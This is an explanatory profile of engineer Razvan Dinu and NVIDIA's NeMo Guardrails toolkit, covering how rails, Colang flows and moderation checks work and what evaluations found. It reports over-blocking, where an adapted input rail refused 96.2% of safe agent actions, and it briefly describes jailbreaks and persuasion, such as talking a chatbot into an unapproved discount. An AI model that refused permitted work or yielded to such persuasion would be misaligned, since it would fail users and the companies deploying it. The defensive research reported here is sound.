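# Razvan Dinu: career and work on NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails

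## Education, doctoral research and companies before NVIDIA

Razvan Dinu is an engineer at the chip company NVIDIA and a joint first author of the 2023 paper on NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit that NVIDIA released in April 2023. Developers use the toolkit to add programmable rails to applications built on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text and generate text in reply to a prompt. A rail, or guardrail, is a rule or check that constrains what an LLM application accepts, does or says. Developers write the programmable rails, which apply outside the model while the application runs. They use a language called Colang to describe conversations and the rules that the conversations must follow.

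Before joining NVIDIA, Dinu studied computer science in Bucharest and wrote a doctoral thesis in Montpellier about software agents on the web. His research was in symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. He also helped found a hospitality software business, a research-sharing platform and a marketplace for freelancers.

### One person in several records

An undated biography, *Razvan Dinu*, in the startup directory RomanianStartups.com describes an entrepreneur with a PhD in artificial intelligence from the University of Montpellier 2 who founded Kleenk, "a platform for researchers". The French national register of theses lists a Razvan Dinu who took a doctorate in computer science at the same university, and Dinu (2012), in *Agents Web*, tested the thesis's proposals by building a platform also called Kleenk. These are almost certainly the same person. Razvan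 and Dinu are both ordinary Romanian names, so the matching name proves little, but the university also matches and Kleenk is an invented word.

A GitHub user name links Dinu's doctoral research to his work at NVIDIA. Dinu uses the name drazvan on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In about April 2017, the drazvan profile showed no personal name, but one of its repositories was a "Phd project on Multi-Agent Systems" and another, masq-it, was an engine for multi-agent systems. Dinu's thesis is based on MASQ, a scheme developed by a very small group in Montpellier. Among the people who published on it there, only Dinu has a name that shortens to drazvan. The Dinu who wrote the thesis is therefore probably the one at NVIDIA, though this is inferred from the matching details and assumes that the account has not changed hands since 2017.

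### Degrees and school prizes

According to the directory biography, Dinu has an undergraduate degree and a master's in computer science from the Politehnica University of Bucharest. The biography has no dates for either degree. Dinu then did a doctorate at Montpellier 2, in the university's laboratory for computer science, robotics and microelectronics, and defended the thesis on 13 December 2012. Jacques Ferber and Tiberiu Stratulat supervised it. Bernard Espinasse chaired the jury, and Virginia Dignum and Laurent Vercouter were the reviewers.

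The biography also lists two silver medals at "international mathematical Olympiads" and 23 first prizes in Romanian mathematics and informatics contests. It reads as if Dinu supplied the text himself, down to the count of school prizes, so the medals need checking. Dinu is not on the Romanian team in the 2000, 2001 or 2003 results of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the most obvious competition to check. The Razvan on the 2001 team is Razvan Iagar, who won bronze.

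The results for these three years neither confirm nor refute the claim in Dinu's founder profile about olympiad medals. Dinu was publishing doctoral research in May 2010 and had already finished two degrees, so Dinu probably left school in the early or middle 2000s and could have won a medal at several other olympiads. The profile's wording is also loose, since an "international" olympiad with a small i might be the Balkan contest or its junior version.

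### MASQ and its formal model

A multi-agent system consists of several software agents that act and interact in a shared environment. Its designer has to describe how an agent decides, what its surroundings permit, which agents can affect each other, and what rules they share. MASQ, short for Multi-Agent Systems based on Quadrants, is a scheme for combining these different elements in one description. Dinu did not invent MASQ, as Stratulat, Ferber and John Tranier had a paper on it in 2009, a year before Dinu's first paper on the subject, according to the publication list that LIRMM, the Montpellier laboratory, hosts for Stratulat.

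The scheme is based on the writer Ken Wilber's four-quadrant model in psychology and social science. It has two axes, internal or external and individual or collective. Each of the four combinations is a perspective on the same system and has its own kind of element.

| | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Minds | Objects and bodies |
| Collective | Cultures | Spaces |

"Mind" is a technical term here for the part of an agent that makes decisions. A mind acts through a body, which is located in a space with other objects. Minds that share a culture interpret what happens in that space in the same way.

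Dinu's contribution was to formalize this mathematically. *A Formal Approach to MASQ (Extended Abstract)* (Dinu, Stratulat and Ferber, 2010) sets out the scheme's principles and the design choices needed to formalize it. The full version, *A Formal Model of Agent Interaction Based on MASQ* (Dinu, Stratulat and Ferber, 2012), defines every quadrant. Researchers, including Virginia Dignum, later Dinu's reviewer, had already used MASQ to model warehouse logistics and simulate trading networks. Dinu, Stratulat and Ferber wanted a formal model because each of these projects had made its own decisions about how the elements should work together, and most had ignored communication between a mind and its body.

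The 2012 paper uses a game of ping-pong as an example. The two players are minds, and the room, table, two rackets and ball are objects. Two relations connect them. *Containment* puts the ball and the rackets in the table and the table in the room, and *embodiment* ties each player to a racket. An object that contains other objects is a space, so the room and the table are spaces. An object that a mind inhabits is a body, so the rackets are bodies. A mind may have several bodies, but two minds cannot share one. The model also includes a "null mind", which marks a body as vacant so that a mind can request it.

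Each object has a state, and a mind never has access to all of it. Sensors on the racket provide certain attributes, here the positions of the ball and the two rackets. The racket can move up or down, and these actions change only its own state. The environment's reaction laws, which here cover movement, reflection and collision, then determine what the ball does. An agent can therefore influence its environment but must wait for the result. It can also detect that another mind is behind an object, but it learns nothing about that mind's contents.

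Put together, a multi-agent system is a triple

S = ⟨M, ε, E⟩

where M is the set of minds, ε is a function that gives each mind its current perceptions, and E is the environment. The environment is a triple as well, E = ⟨σ, ρ, R⟩: its present state σ, the sensors ρ that belong to each body, and the reaction laws R. The system moves to a new state when a mind acts through a body, when a reaction law applies, or when sensors update what a mind perceives. Minds can also take up and drop bodies along the way.

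Culture is harder to formalise because it exists only inside minds, and MASQ makes no assumptions about their internal structure. Dinu and colleagues therefore defined a minimal model of a mind, consisting of a store of strings in a small formal language and three modules. One module turns perceptions into strings, one reasons over the strings and one sends out actions. Some strings state plain facts, such as the ball being in the room. Others attach an attitude to a fact, such as a belief, a desire, an intention or a "deontic" attitude (obligation, permission or prohibition).

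Shared rules then take a form that the philosopher John Searle used to explain social institutions: X counts as Y in context C. In the formal language, such a rule is

⇒ ((context) → (content))

and a mind applies it if, whenever the context is among its strings, the matching content is there too. Rules of this kind can do two jobs. A *constitutive* rule creates a new sort of fact. For example, during a match, a ball that misses the table could count as a fault, although "fault" is nowhere in the physical scene. A *regulative* rule, or norm, has an obligation, a permission or a prohibition as its content. The set of attitudes that a group holds in common is its ethos, and an institution is an ethos made up entirely of count-as rules.

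These norms only loosely resemble programmable rails, because a norm in the 2012 model sits inside each mind that adopts it, among the strings that mind reasons with, while a programmable rail sits outside the LLM. The paper only defines the model. It contains no experiment and no theorem about the systems one could build with it, and for lack of space it does not show groups and institutions in use. The masq-it repository suggests that Dinu at least started writing working software.

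### Agents for the web

The thesis applied MASQ to the World Wide Web, which Dinu described as the largest environment in which software agents can interact. The Web had used agents from the start, in areas such as search engines and online commerce, but without the full power of AI and multi-agent systems. Dinu wanted agents to be central to the online experience, so that people would talk to them instead of "just using yet another application or website". This goal is the clearest thematic link between his doctorate and his later work on conversational LLM applications.

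In his thesis, Dinu proposed a web agent model built on MASQ. He chose MASQ because people adopt a new technology more widely when its concepts are simple, and he judged it the best compromise between simplicity, generality and fit with the web. He identified three obstacles to building web agents: the integration of bodies, web semantics (making the meaning of web content available to programs) and user friendliness. He concentrated on the first two and offered a set of principles for what he called "strong web agents". He largely left user friendliness aside, which is an odd gap because the project aimed to get ordinary people talking to agents.

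In related work, Dinu studied how components interact inside a single agent. An agent that handles complex situations needs many components, from simple input and output modules to sophisticated AI techniques, and these don't naturally fit together. Dinu, Stratulat and Ferber (2012), in *A Symbolic Layer for Autonomous Component-Based Software Agents*, proposed a shared layer of symbols between them. The layer is a generalised hypergraph, a network in which one link can join any number of nodes, and patterns in it trigger interactions between components. For example, if a speech module added symbols representing a spoken question, a pattern that matches questions could trigger a search module without the programmer having to connect the two modules directly. The list at LIRMM shows that the same three researchers continued this work in a 2013 book chapter.

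### Kleenk

Kleenk was the test case for Dinu's thesis. In the abstract he calls it "award winning" but does not name the award. The fullest account of Kleenk is a chapter from after his defence. Its first author was Andrei-Adnan Ismail of the Politehnica University of Bucharest, Dinu's old university, so Dinu was still working with people there.

*Kleenks* (Ismail, Dinu and colleagues, 2014) begins with a weakness in Linked Data, the movement Tim Berners-Lee pioneered to publish data in a form that programs can read and connect. The data consists of triples, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. Most triples were generated from existing databases and web pages by programs that could find only explicit relations and had to check their own results. The output was also small compared with the web. The largest collection held 4.7 billion triples, while the web had passed a trillion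 pages in 2008.

Their answer was the kleenk, short for "collaborative link" and pronounced "clink". It has a source, a target and a type, as a triple does, but it also carries contents: a description from its creator, comments from other people or programs, and ratings. In the chapter's example, a doctoral student named Rob reads a paper X that contains an efficient implementation of an algorithm from paper Y. He creates a kleenk from X to Y of the type "efficient implementation of" and explains in the description what makes the implementation efficient. Another researcher comments that the speed-up appears only for a certain class of input. A younger student who later finds X sees all of this at once, whereas a citation would have shown only that X mentions Y.

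Programs can contribute on the same terms as people. They can scan papers and create "A cites B" kleenks in bulk, so that the site isn't empty for new users, and people then rate and correct the results. A spam filter can also vote against something a person wrote. Ismail and colleagues expected this mutual checking to let linked data grow without losing quality.

They stored each kleenk by turning the link itself into an object with its own identifier, to which a database can attach a creator, comments and ratings. This method, called reification, was already part of the Linked Data standards. It increases the number of triples and requires rewriting queries, but they accepted these known drawbacks because a kleenk needs many different kinds of information attached to it.

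The website, kleenk.com, applied this to scientific literature. Researchers could import papers from publishers' pages or bibliography files, link them, and group the links under tags. Each kleenk was private, shared with chosen colleagues, or public. A map showed the links, with thicker lines for more highly rated ones, and a news feed listed changes for users.

The other application, ElderMonitor, was a prototype in a Bucharest laboratory. It used 9 Kinect cameras and 20 small Arduino boards with microphones and light and proximity sensors to track an elderly person living alone. The system recorded each position as a kleenk and linked it to the camera image that served as proof, so a carer could check the image and correct the system.

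Both systems existed, whereas many proposals of this kind are never built. It is unclear how well they worked, because the chapter gives no user numbers for kleenk.com and no measurements of whether the feedback between people and programs improved the links. It postpones one plan, new measures of scientific influence, until the platform "gains enough traction", which suggests that it had not done so by 2014.

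### Logik Software and 3Desk

The directory biography says Dinu founded Kleenk, though it is unclear whether there was ever a company behind the website. It also says he co-founded Logik Software, which sounds more like an established business. It describes Logik Software as "one of the leading hospitality businesses in Romania", with hundreds of active installations. The biography is the only source for the co-founding and the installations, and its description resembles what founders write about their own companies.

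Both ventures came before 3Desk, which Dinu also founded. The directory's entry describes 3Desk as a marketplace for freelancers and contractors who work face to face, unlike sites such as Elance and oDesk, where the work happens online. Its address was in New Barnet, north London. It had fewer than ten employees and had raised a seed round. In its pitch, the company predicted that more than half of the American workforce would be temporary by 2020, and that in twenty years an entire Harvard MBA class would choose to freelance. The directory now lists 3Desk as closed.

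The entry doesn't name a founder, so Dinu's part in 3Desk also depends on the biography. Neither page gives a date for the company's start or end. The description mentions oDesk, which was renamed Upwork in 2015, so it was probably written before then. The next dated evidence is the GitHub profile from spring 2017, which shows no contributions by drazvan over the previous twelve months.

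## How NeMo Guardrails works and what its first tests showed

By 2023 Dinu was at NVIDIA, working on software that controls what a chatbot does. In *NeMo Guardrails*, Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) described a runtime that sits between the user and the LLM and applies the developer's Colang rules. The developer can edit these rules without retraining the model, and can keep them after switching to another company's model.

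### One political question, step by step

Colang rules use canonical forms, which are short natural-language statements of what a message means, such as "ask about politics". A rule that looked for exact words would miss most of the ways people can ask the same thing. Developers use canonical forms to write flows, which are sequences of conversational steps. Older chatbot tools also sorted messages by intent, but from a closed list. In NeMo Guardrails, the LLM writes the canonical form and can produce one that the developer never defined.

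A rail against political talk takes six lines. This one follows an example in the toolkit's repository, which Mintlify's *Colang 1.0 Examples* reproduces, but with different sample questions:

```
define user ask about politics
  "Who should win the next election?"
  "Is the government doing a good job?"

define flow politics
  user ask about politics
  bot refuse to respond
```

Suppose someone asks the bot whether to vote for the governing party. The runtime turns the question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and searches a database of the developer's sample messages for the nearest ones. NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts* explains that the runtime then puts the five closest samples into a prompt, along with general instructions, a sample conversation and the conversation so far. The LLM completes the prompt with the canonical form of the new question, here "ask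 about politics". It runs at temperature 0, the setting that produces its most probable answer.

The runtime then looks for a matching flow. It finds the politics flow, whose next line is "bot refuse to respond", so it doesn't need the LLM to choose the next step. If no flow matched, the runtime would prompt the LLM for a next step. Rebedea and colleagues give the example of a travel bot with a flow for booking bus tickets. When a customer asks for a flight instead, the LLM should generate a similar flow.

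Finally, the LLM writes the refusal at a higher temperature so that the wording can vary. If the developer has written the refusal in advance, the runtime sends it word for word.

The political question therefore takes two LLM calls, or one if the refusal is prewritten. A question that matches no flow takes three. In NVIDIA's demonstration, a greeting with a prewritten reply took one call and 0.48 seconds, while a question about the capital of France took three calls and 1.79 seconds.

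The politics flow always applies once the runtime has the right canonical form. Getting that form is less certain because it depends on how the LLM interprets the message.

### Topical and execution rails

The politics rule is a topical rail, which steers the dialogue. Simply instructing the LLM to stay on topic is weaker. In NVIDIA's tutorial *Topical Rails*, a user gets past such an instruction, and adding a rail written as a flow makes the bot refuse again.

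Execution rails call actions, which are Python functions that can do almost anything. Topical and execution rails often work together. In one sample application, a flow recognises a maths question and calls an action that sends it to the WolframAlpha engine. Rebedea and colleagues also supplied four ready-made safety checks, which all work by prompting an LLM with a yes/no question.

Input moderation checks whether the user's message would make a model break its moderation policies, and output moderation checks whether the reply is legal, ethical and harmless. The fact-checking rail is for bots that look things up, and checks whether the retrieved text supports the bot's answer. It cannot catch errors in the retrieved text.

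The hallucination rail is for questions with no source to check against. It gets several answers to the same question from the LLM and checks whether one of them agrees with the rest. This relies on invented facts tending to change from one attempt to the next, so the rail would miss a mistake that the model makes every time.

The developer decides what happens after a failed check. In the sample flows, a standard message replaces a reply that fails moderation, while a suspected hallucination stays on screen with a warning.

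### The 2023 tests

Rebedea and colleagues tested the rails mainly on two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, and a few small open models. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the results show how the toolkit performed in 2023.

Dinu and his coauthors tested topical rails on 231 customer messages to a bank, covering 77 intents. They turned each intent into a canonical form with a simple flow and counted how often the LLM produced the right form, first requiring an exact match and then accepting wording close in meaning.

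| Model | Exact match | Looser match |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 77% | 82% |
| llama2-13b-chat | 76% | – |
| falcon-7b-instruct | 70% | 76% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 38% | 73% |
| dolly-v2-3b | 32% | 62% |

The exact score for gpt-3.5-turbo was low partly because the model worded canonical forms in its own way. Even at the best result, 82%, the model misread about 42 of the 231 messages. Banking intents are finely divided, though, and text-davinci-003 reached 89% on a second set of 226 messages with broader, small-talk intents. Rebedea and colleagues concluded that topical rails can successfully guide conversations, but their evidence is narrower, since they scored single messages rather than conversations over many turns.

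The moderation test used 200 prompts from datasets published by the AI company Anthropic. Half were harmful prompts rated highest for drawing bad responses out of a model, and half were genuine requests for help.

| Model | Rails | Harmful prompts blocked | Helpful prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | None | 24% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003 | Input only | 87% | 3% |
| text-davinci-003 | Input and output | 97% | 5% |
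| gpt-3.5-turbo | None | 93% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Input and output | Close to 99% | 2% |

In tests with 100 harmful and 100 helpful prompts, adding the rails to gpt-3.5-turbo blocked about six more harmful prompts but also two helpful ones. The result for text-davinci-003 is more impressive, because that model blocked few harmful prompts on its own. The harmful prompts were written before the toolkit existed, so nobody had designed them to get past its rails.

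Both OpenAI models were right about 80% of the time on fact-checking, where guessing would give 50%. Each test question came with a source text and an answer. In half the cases, text-davinci-003 had changed the correct answer into a similar one that the source didn't support. The gpt-3.5-turbo model was better at spotting these false answers, while text-davinci-003 was better at accepting the true ones. Perhaps text-davinci-003 had trouble detecting the false answers because it had written them, but the test wasn't designed to check this.

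To test for hallucination, Rebedea and colleagues wrote only 20 questions, each with a false premise, such as when the undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico was established. A model passed if it declined to answer or warned that it might be wrong. Text-davinci-003 did neither for any question on its own, and the rail caught 70% of the questions. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the rail raised the score from 65% (13 questions) to 95% (19 questions). An appendix gives this gain as 25%, but these figures make it 30 percentage points, a difference of one question if the appendix also means percentage points.

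If the 20 questions were a random sample of such questions, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 43% to 82% without the rail and 76% to 99% with it. The rail probably helps, but 20 questions are too few to estimate precisely how much. A bigger problem is that every question had a false premise. A rail that flagged every answer, true or false, would have scored 100%, so the test doesn't measure how often the rail casts doubt on correct answers.

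Rebedea and colleagues estimated that a reply with the rails takes about three times as long and costs about three times as much as an ordinary LLM call, because each of the three stages depends on the result of the one before.

### Should programmable rails stand alone?

Rebedea and colleagues called their approach imperfect and said NeMo Guardrails should not be used alone, especially for safety. They recommended combining it with embedded rails, the constraints that training puts into the model itself. They presented the sample applications as demonstrations that developers should strengthen and test before using in production. In its launch post, NVIDIA had also called the toolkit "highly complementary" to training with human feedback. The moderation results fit this advice. With both moderation rails on, the model with stronger embedded rails still blocked slightly more harmful prompts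 and fewer helpful ones.

After replicating NeMo Guardrails and two other open-source tools, Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024) judged in *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* that the effectiveness of NeMo Guardrails was "closely tied to the performance of the KNN method". KNN, or k-nearest neighbours, is the search that finds sample messages resembling the user's question. If it retrieves the wrong samples, the LLM starts from misleading examples and the right flow may never begin. Dong and colleagues also objected that all three tools provided basic infrastructure without a thorough study of whether developers could build a satisfactory guardrail from it.

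The toolkit's developers do not seem to have replied directly, but NVIDIA's documentation answers part of the criticism. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, the nearest sample determines the canonical form only if the developer turns on an "embeddings only" mode. Otherwise, the LLM determines the form and can depart from the samples. The mode is off by default, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*.

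NVIDIA warns, however, that these rails depend strongly on the number and quality of the examples. The banking test supports this: text-davinci-003's exact matches dropped from 77% with the full set of stored samples to 65% with three samples per intent and 50% with one. Dong and colleagues were therefore right that the rails are only as good as what the LLM is given. The 2023 tests never compared search methods, so it is unknown how much of this is due to the search itself.

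### Later evaluations

Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) ran one of the more useful outside tests, described in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*. They wanted an LLM to read security alerts and recommend responses, even though an attacker may have written part of the text. They put the toolkit in front of a 14-billion-parameter model and tested it with 200 hostile inputs and 1,000 ordinary log lines. The rails stayed close to the defaults, apart from some wording changed to suit security logs and a small topical flow.

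With the rails, the system caught 94.5% of hostile inputs, up from 25.0%, and wrongly blocked only one ordinary line. The median response time rose from 0.31 seconds to 14.14, far more than the threefold increase of 2023. This was mostly because the model without rails gave only a short verdict, while a message that passed the rails needed three much longer calls. Koutidis and colleagues concluded that the system was too slow to act automatically in real time. They also tried letting a smaller model decide which messages needed the full check, which cut the median to 0.18 seconds but reduced the share of hostile inputs caught to 58.0%.

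Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) argue in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that trade-offs like this are unavoidable, and that letting less harm through means less useful answers, more wrongly blocked requests or longer waits. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells a competing product, but the security test fits their argument well.

The toolkit did much worse at a job it wasn't built for. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents a system for checking the actions of AI agents, adapted the toolkit's input rail for comparison and found that it blocked 96.2% of safe actions, including routine programming commands. The paper attributed this to the rail's design for chatbots, where an unnecessary refusal does little harm, and ruled out poor tuning. That is hard to accept, because another method in the comparison used the same LLM and wrongly blocked only 7.5%. The paper's custom prompt for the rail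 could be the cause.

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) raises a more theoretical objection, that toolkits of this kind typically check individual inputs and outputs and guarantee little about a long series of interactions. The objection applies better to the moderation rails than to flows, which can extend over many turns, though a flow covers only the sequences that someone anticipated and wrote down.

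### The toolkit in 2026

NVIDIA now sorts rails into five main types, according to where they act.

| Type | What it acts on |
|---|---|
| Input | The user's message, which the rail can reject or alter |
| Dialog | Canonical forms, and through them the bot's next step |
| Retrieval | Passages from documents, before they reach the LLM |
| Execution | What goes into and comes out of the developer's actions |
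| Output | The LLM's reply, which the rail can reject or alter |

The terms have changed since the paper. The politics rule would now be called a dialog rail, and the moderation checks, which Rebedea and colleagues classed as execution rails, are now called input and output rails. NVIDIA has also added tool rails, which check an LLM's requests to use outside software and the results that come back.

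Colang has a second version, but the first is still the default. Colang 1.0 was mainly for text, could not run several flows at once and slowed down as the number of events in a conversation grew. NVIDIA rebuilt the language and its runtime for Colang 2.0, which runs flows in parallel. According to NVIDIA's *Colang Guide*, an alpha version arrived with release 0.8 of the toolkit and a beta with 0.9. Colang 2.0 is still in beta as of 0.24.1, the newest release in NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. The *Colang Guide* also warns that the built-in rails are not yet fully usable from Colang 2.0. This warning may be out of date, since NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support* lists nearly all of their checks as working in both versions.

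Many applications no longer need to run Colang. NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support* describes two engines. LLMRails runs everything, including flows. IORails is faster and calls input, output and tool checks directly, and the toolkit's recommended setup selects it whenever the developer's configuration allows. IORails can shorten the wait for input checks by generating a reply while they run and discarding it if a check fails. However, it can't run dialog flows, so the politics rule still needs LLMRails. It also doesn't reduce the delay caused by the three dialogue stages, a delay that Rebedea and colleagues acknowledged in 2023.

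Rebedea and colleagues had also hoped to supplement their prompted checks with specially trained models, and NVIDIA now has separate models for content safety, jailbreak detection and keeping to a topic. The topic model, described in NVIDIA's *Topic Control*, is an alternative to writing flows like the one for politics. NVIDIA's NemoGuard-8B came fourth of fourteen entries in a comparison of English-language safety classifiers in *OpenGuardrails* (2025). Its average F1 score, which combines how much harmful content a model catches with how often the content it flags is harmful, was 84.2 out of 100. OpenGuardrails' own model came first with 87.1.

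*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer NVIDIA model. Makesh Sreedhar, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, was also a co-author of this one. The model has 4 billion parameters, checks text and images in 12 languages, and can apply a policy that the developer writes in ordinary language. On harmful requests involving images, it scored an F1 of 0.81 (on a scale from 0 to 1), against 0.68 for the best alternative tested. On text prompts alone, it scored 0.85, behind the specialised Qwen3Guard at 0.89.

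It is also fast, averaging about 33 milliseconds per check against a custom text policy. The prompted input check in NVIDIA's tutorial took roughly half a second, though under different conditions. Its main weakness is with documents, since it sometimes mistakes harmless forms and scanned pages for unsafe content.

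## Dinu's role, colleagues and present position at NVIDIA

### Joining NVIDIA and the start of the project

Dinu was at NVIDIA by October 2023, when Rebedea and colleagues listed the company as the affiliation of all five authors. It is unclear when he started, because his GitHub profile from spring 2017 doesn't name an employer and the date 3Desk closed is unknown. His job title is also unclear. "Engineer" fairly describes his work on the toolkit, but NVIDIA may not have called him that.

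The project's history gives a weak clue to when Dinu joined NVIDIA. In *Right on Track*, Cohen announced the toolkit's release in April 2023 and called it "the product of several years' research". If Dinu took part in that research from the beginning, he had probably joined by about 2021. But he could have joined partway through, and the "several years" may well include earlier work on dialogue systems.

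Most of that research happened out of public view. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the public repository to 18 April 2023, the same month as the release, so we can't tell from it who started the project or first thought of Colang. The summary of NVIDIA's technical launch post credits the language to the company without naming an inventor. Dinu is an obvious candidate, since his doctoral work included a small formal language for agents and he wanted people to talk to software, but this is a guess.

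### The other authors

The paper lists Traian Rebedea and Dinu as equal contributors, so Rebedea's name coming first doesn't mean he did more. It is unclear whether the two knew each other before NVIDIA.

Rebedea worked on the research and the code. The toolkit's early release notes, in NVIDIA's *Releases*, credit him with a guide to using input and output rails on their own. He also fixed the evaluation of topical rails so that repeating a test with the same random seed gave the same test messages.

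In 2025 he was the contact for a tutorial at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. The slides, ACL's *Guardrails and Security for LLMs* (2025), group safety measures by whether they act during training, during text generation or afterwards. NeMo Guardrails is in the last group, as an example of "complex ad-hoc systems". This placement is odd because an input rail acts before the model generates anything.

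Christopher Parisien and Makesh Sreedhar contributed a central idea, canonical forms, which came from their 2022 work. Sreedhar also wrote code for the toolkit, including the connection to NVIDIA's topic-control model added in version 0.11.1. Parisien's part in the toolkit after the paper is less clear.

### Was Dinu the lead developer?

Commits are the obvious place to look for an answer. Ecosyste.ms counted 2,514 commits by 75 people as of March 2025. It doesn't break them down by person or by year, but it does publish a score for how widely the work is spread, which is 1 minus the busiest committer's share:

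1 − 812/2,514 = 0.677

The most active committer therefore made 812 commits, or 32% of the total. That person could be Dinu, though at least two colleagues are also plausible. Unless Dinu used more than one identity, he made no more than about a third of the commits up to that point. The total had grown to 3,625 by May 2026, according to NVIDIA's repository page.

The release notes are more informative because many entries include an account name. Most entries describe a pull request, which is a proposed change of one or more commits. The table shows how many entries include an account name in four consecutive releases from NVIDIA's *Releases*.

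| Account | 0.10.0 | 0.10.1 | 0.11.0 | 0.11.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pouyanpi | 30 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| schuellc-nvidia | 11 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| drazvan (Dinu) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 57 | 2 | 23 | 8 |

Dinu made 14% of the changes in version 0.10.0. A copy of the changelog at Safety CLI, a service that checks Python packages for security problems, credits him with the same eight changes.

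Dinu's larger changes included new tools for evaluating a guardrails configuration, and he later added tags to their interface. He also brought the library of ready-made rails to Colang 2.0 and began the support for exceptions, which signal to the surrounding program that something has interrupted normal processing. His smaller changes included two bug fixes and an addition to the prompt template for GPT-3.5.

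A simple count gives a one-line fix the same weight as a new library, so it probably understates Dinu's contribution. NVIDIA highlighted five features in version 0.10.0, and Dinu worked on two of them, the Colang 2.0 library and exceptions. Pouyanpi built the content safety module and a tool for converting old Colang files, and schuellc-nvidia built the debugging tool.

The release notes are least helpful for the period when Dinu may have been most active. In version 0.8.0, 16 of the 33 numbered changes have no name attached, and none of the other 17 is credited to Dinu. Some of the 16 may be his, since people who write release notes often credit others and leave their own entries blank, but there is no way to tell which.

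The release notes for version 0.8.0 list both Rebedea and Sreedhar as new contributors, which on GitHub means that the project had just accepted their first pull requests. Neither of them, then, had been contributing to the public repository through pull requests during the toolkit's first months. Someone else presumably did most of that early work, most likely Dinu, the other joint first author, although the list omits changes that people made directly without a pull request.

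Dinu also handled at least one major release, version 0.9.0, which introduced the beta of Colang 2.0. He announced it as drazvan in *Release v0.9.0*. GitHub generated that post from the release, so he very probably published the release too. It came out in about May 2024, according to *github NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails v0.9.0*, a page on a site that tracks software updates.

The person who publishes a release may not have written its contents. The notes credit the first preview of Colang 2.0 to an account called schuellc, almost certainly the same person as schuellc-nvidia. In version 0.10.0, nearly all of that person's changes were to Colang 2.0 and its debugging tools. schuellc is therefore the best-documented candidate for main programmer of Colang 2.0, with Dinu working on the rails that run on it.

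Even a complete commit history would show only who wrote the code. A lead developer may commit very little and spend most of the week reviewing other people's changes, writing design documents or deciding what to build next. Dinu's record of reviews and design documents is unclear, as is whether NVIDIA ever gave him a lead's title.

It is therefore plausible but unproven that Dinu was the "lead developer" until mid-2024. Equal first authorship, the 0.9.0 release and the substantial features in 0.10.0 are good evidence that he was one of the toolkit's principal developers. He was not writing most of the changes by version 0.10.0, and may not have done so earlier.

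### Cohen's account of the design

Jonathan Cohen was the senior figure among the five authors. NVIDIA's short biography, *Jonathan Cohen*, describes him as a senior director who led the company's speech and language software, including NeMo, the platform the toolkit belongs to. He had spent eight years at NVIDIA and three at Apple before returning. His 2023 announcement doesn't mention Dinu.

Cohen, by then NVIDIA's vice president of applied research, later discussed the toolkit with Krishna Gade, founder of the AI monitoring company Fiddler AI. In Fiddler AI's *Inference, Guardrails, and Observability for LLMs with Jonathan Cohen*, Cohen said the original design started from the idea that "NVIDIA's not gonna solve the guard railing problem". He compared the problem to computer security, which no single company could expect to solve. NVIDIA would include some of its own techniques, but the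 toolkit would mainly orchestrate those the wider community was developing.

A developer who already has a model for detecting jailbreaks (attempts to talk an LLM out of its restrictions) can have the toolkit call that model. Cohen recommended using Llama Guard, a safety model from Meta, for this. Gade also had an interest in the idea, since Fiddler AI had connected its own checks to the toolkit.

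The event page, Fiddler AI's *AI Explained* (2024), dates the conversation to 7 November 2024 but also carries a cancellation notice, so the recording may be later. Either way, Cohen was looking back, and the release notes only partly support his account. Outside safety services first appear in version 0.6.0, which added moderation by the company ActiveFence. Llama Guard followed in 0.7.0, and checks from three more companies in 0.9.1. The four ready-made checks in the 2023 paper were NVIDIA's own prompts to an LLM.

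However, actions could already call almost any outside software in 2023, and the launch announcement featured the creator of LangChain, a popular toolkit for connecting LLMs to other programs. The first design clearly allowed for other people's techniques. It is harder to establish whether orchestrating them was the main purpose "from the very beginning", as Cohen said.

Cohen also explained why a safety toolkit is built around a language for dialogue. Computer security had traditionally dealt with APIs, the structured interfaces through which programs exchange requests, and attackers looked for requests that the developer hadn't foreseen. When a company puts a chatbot in front of its API, people can make requests in ordinary conversation, so an attacker can use persuasion. A customer might, for example, talk the chatbot into offering a discount that the company never approved.

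His answer was to treat the chatbot somewhat like a new customer service employee, who gets a book of policies and whose calls a supervisor reviews. Colang can express the policies. In one of his examples, a rule has the bot politely end the conversation after a customer is rude five times in a row without making a real request. Cohen accepted Gade's description of the toolkit as a rules engine but called it "fuzzy", because a model has to judge whether the customer was rude.

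The comparison explains the purpose of flows well but, as the banking test showed, makes them sound more dependable than they are.

### Dinu's own statements

Cohen was speaking for NVIDIA, and the advice in the 2023 paper against relying on the toolkit alone came from all five authors. Dinu may share both views, but he stated neither on his own. The clearest example of text posted under his own account is the announcement of version 0.9.0. Because it is a release note written in the company's "we", it covers the project's plans but includes little about how he personally thinks developers should control LLMs.

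The announcement suggests using Colang 2.0 for complex guardrails, but also for retrieving information from documents, agents that carry out business processes, and interactive avatars. According to the release notes, the new version borrows terms and syntax from Python to make it easier to learn, and reduces the language to a smaller set of core concepts (flows, events and actions).

This resembles Dinu's preference for simple concepts when he chose MASQ for his thesis, but it may be a coincidence. Simplicity is a common aim in language design, and schuellc wrote much of Colang 2.0.

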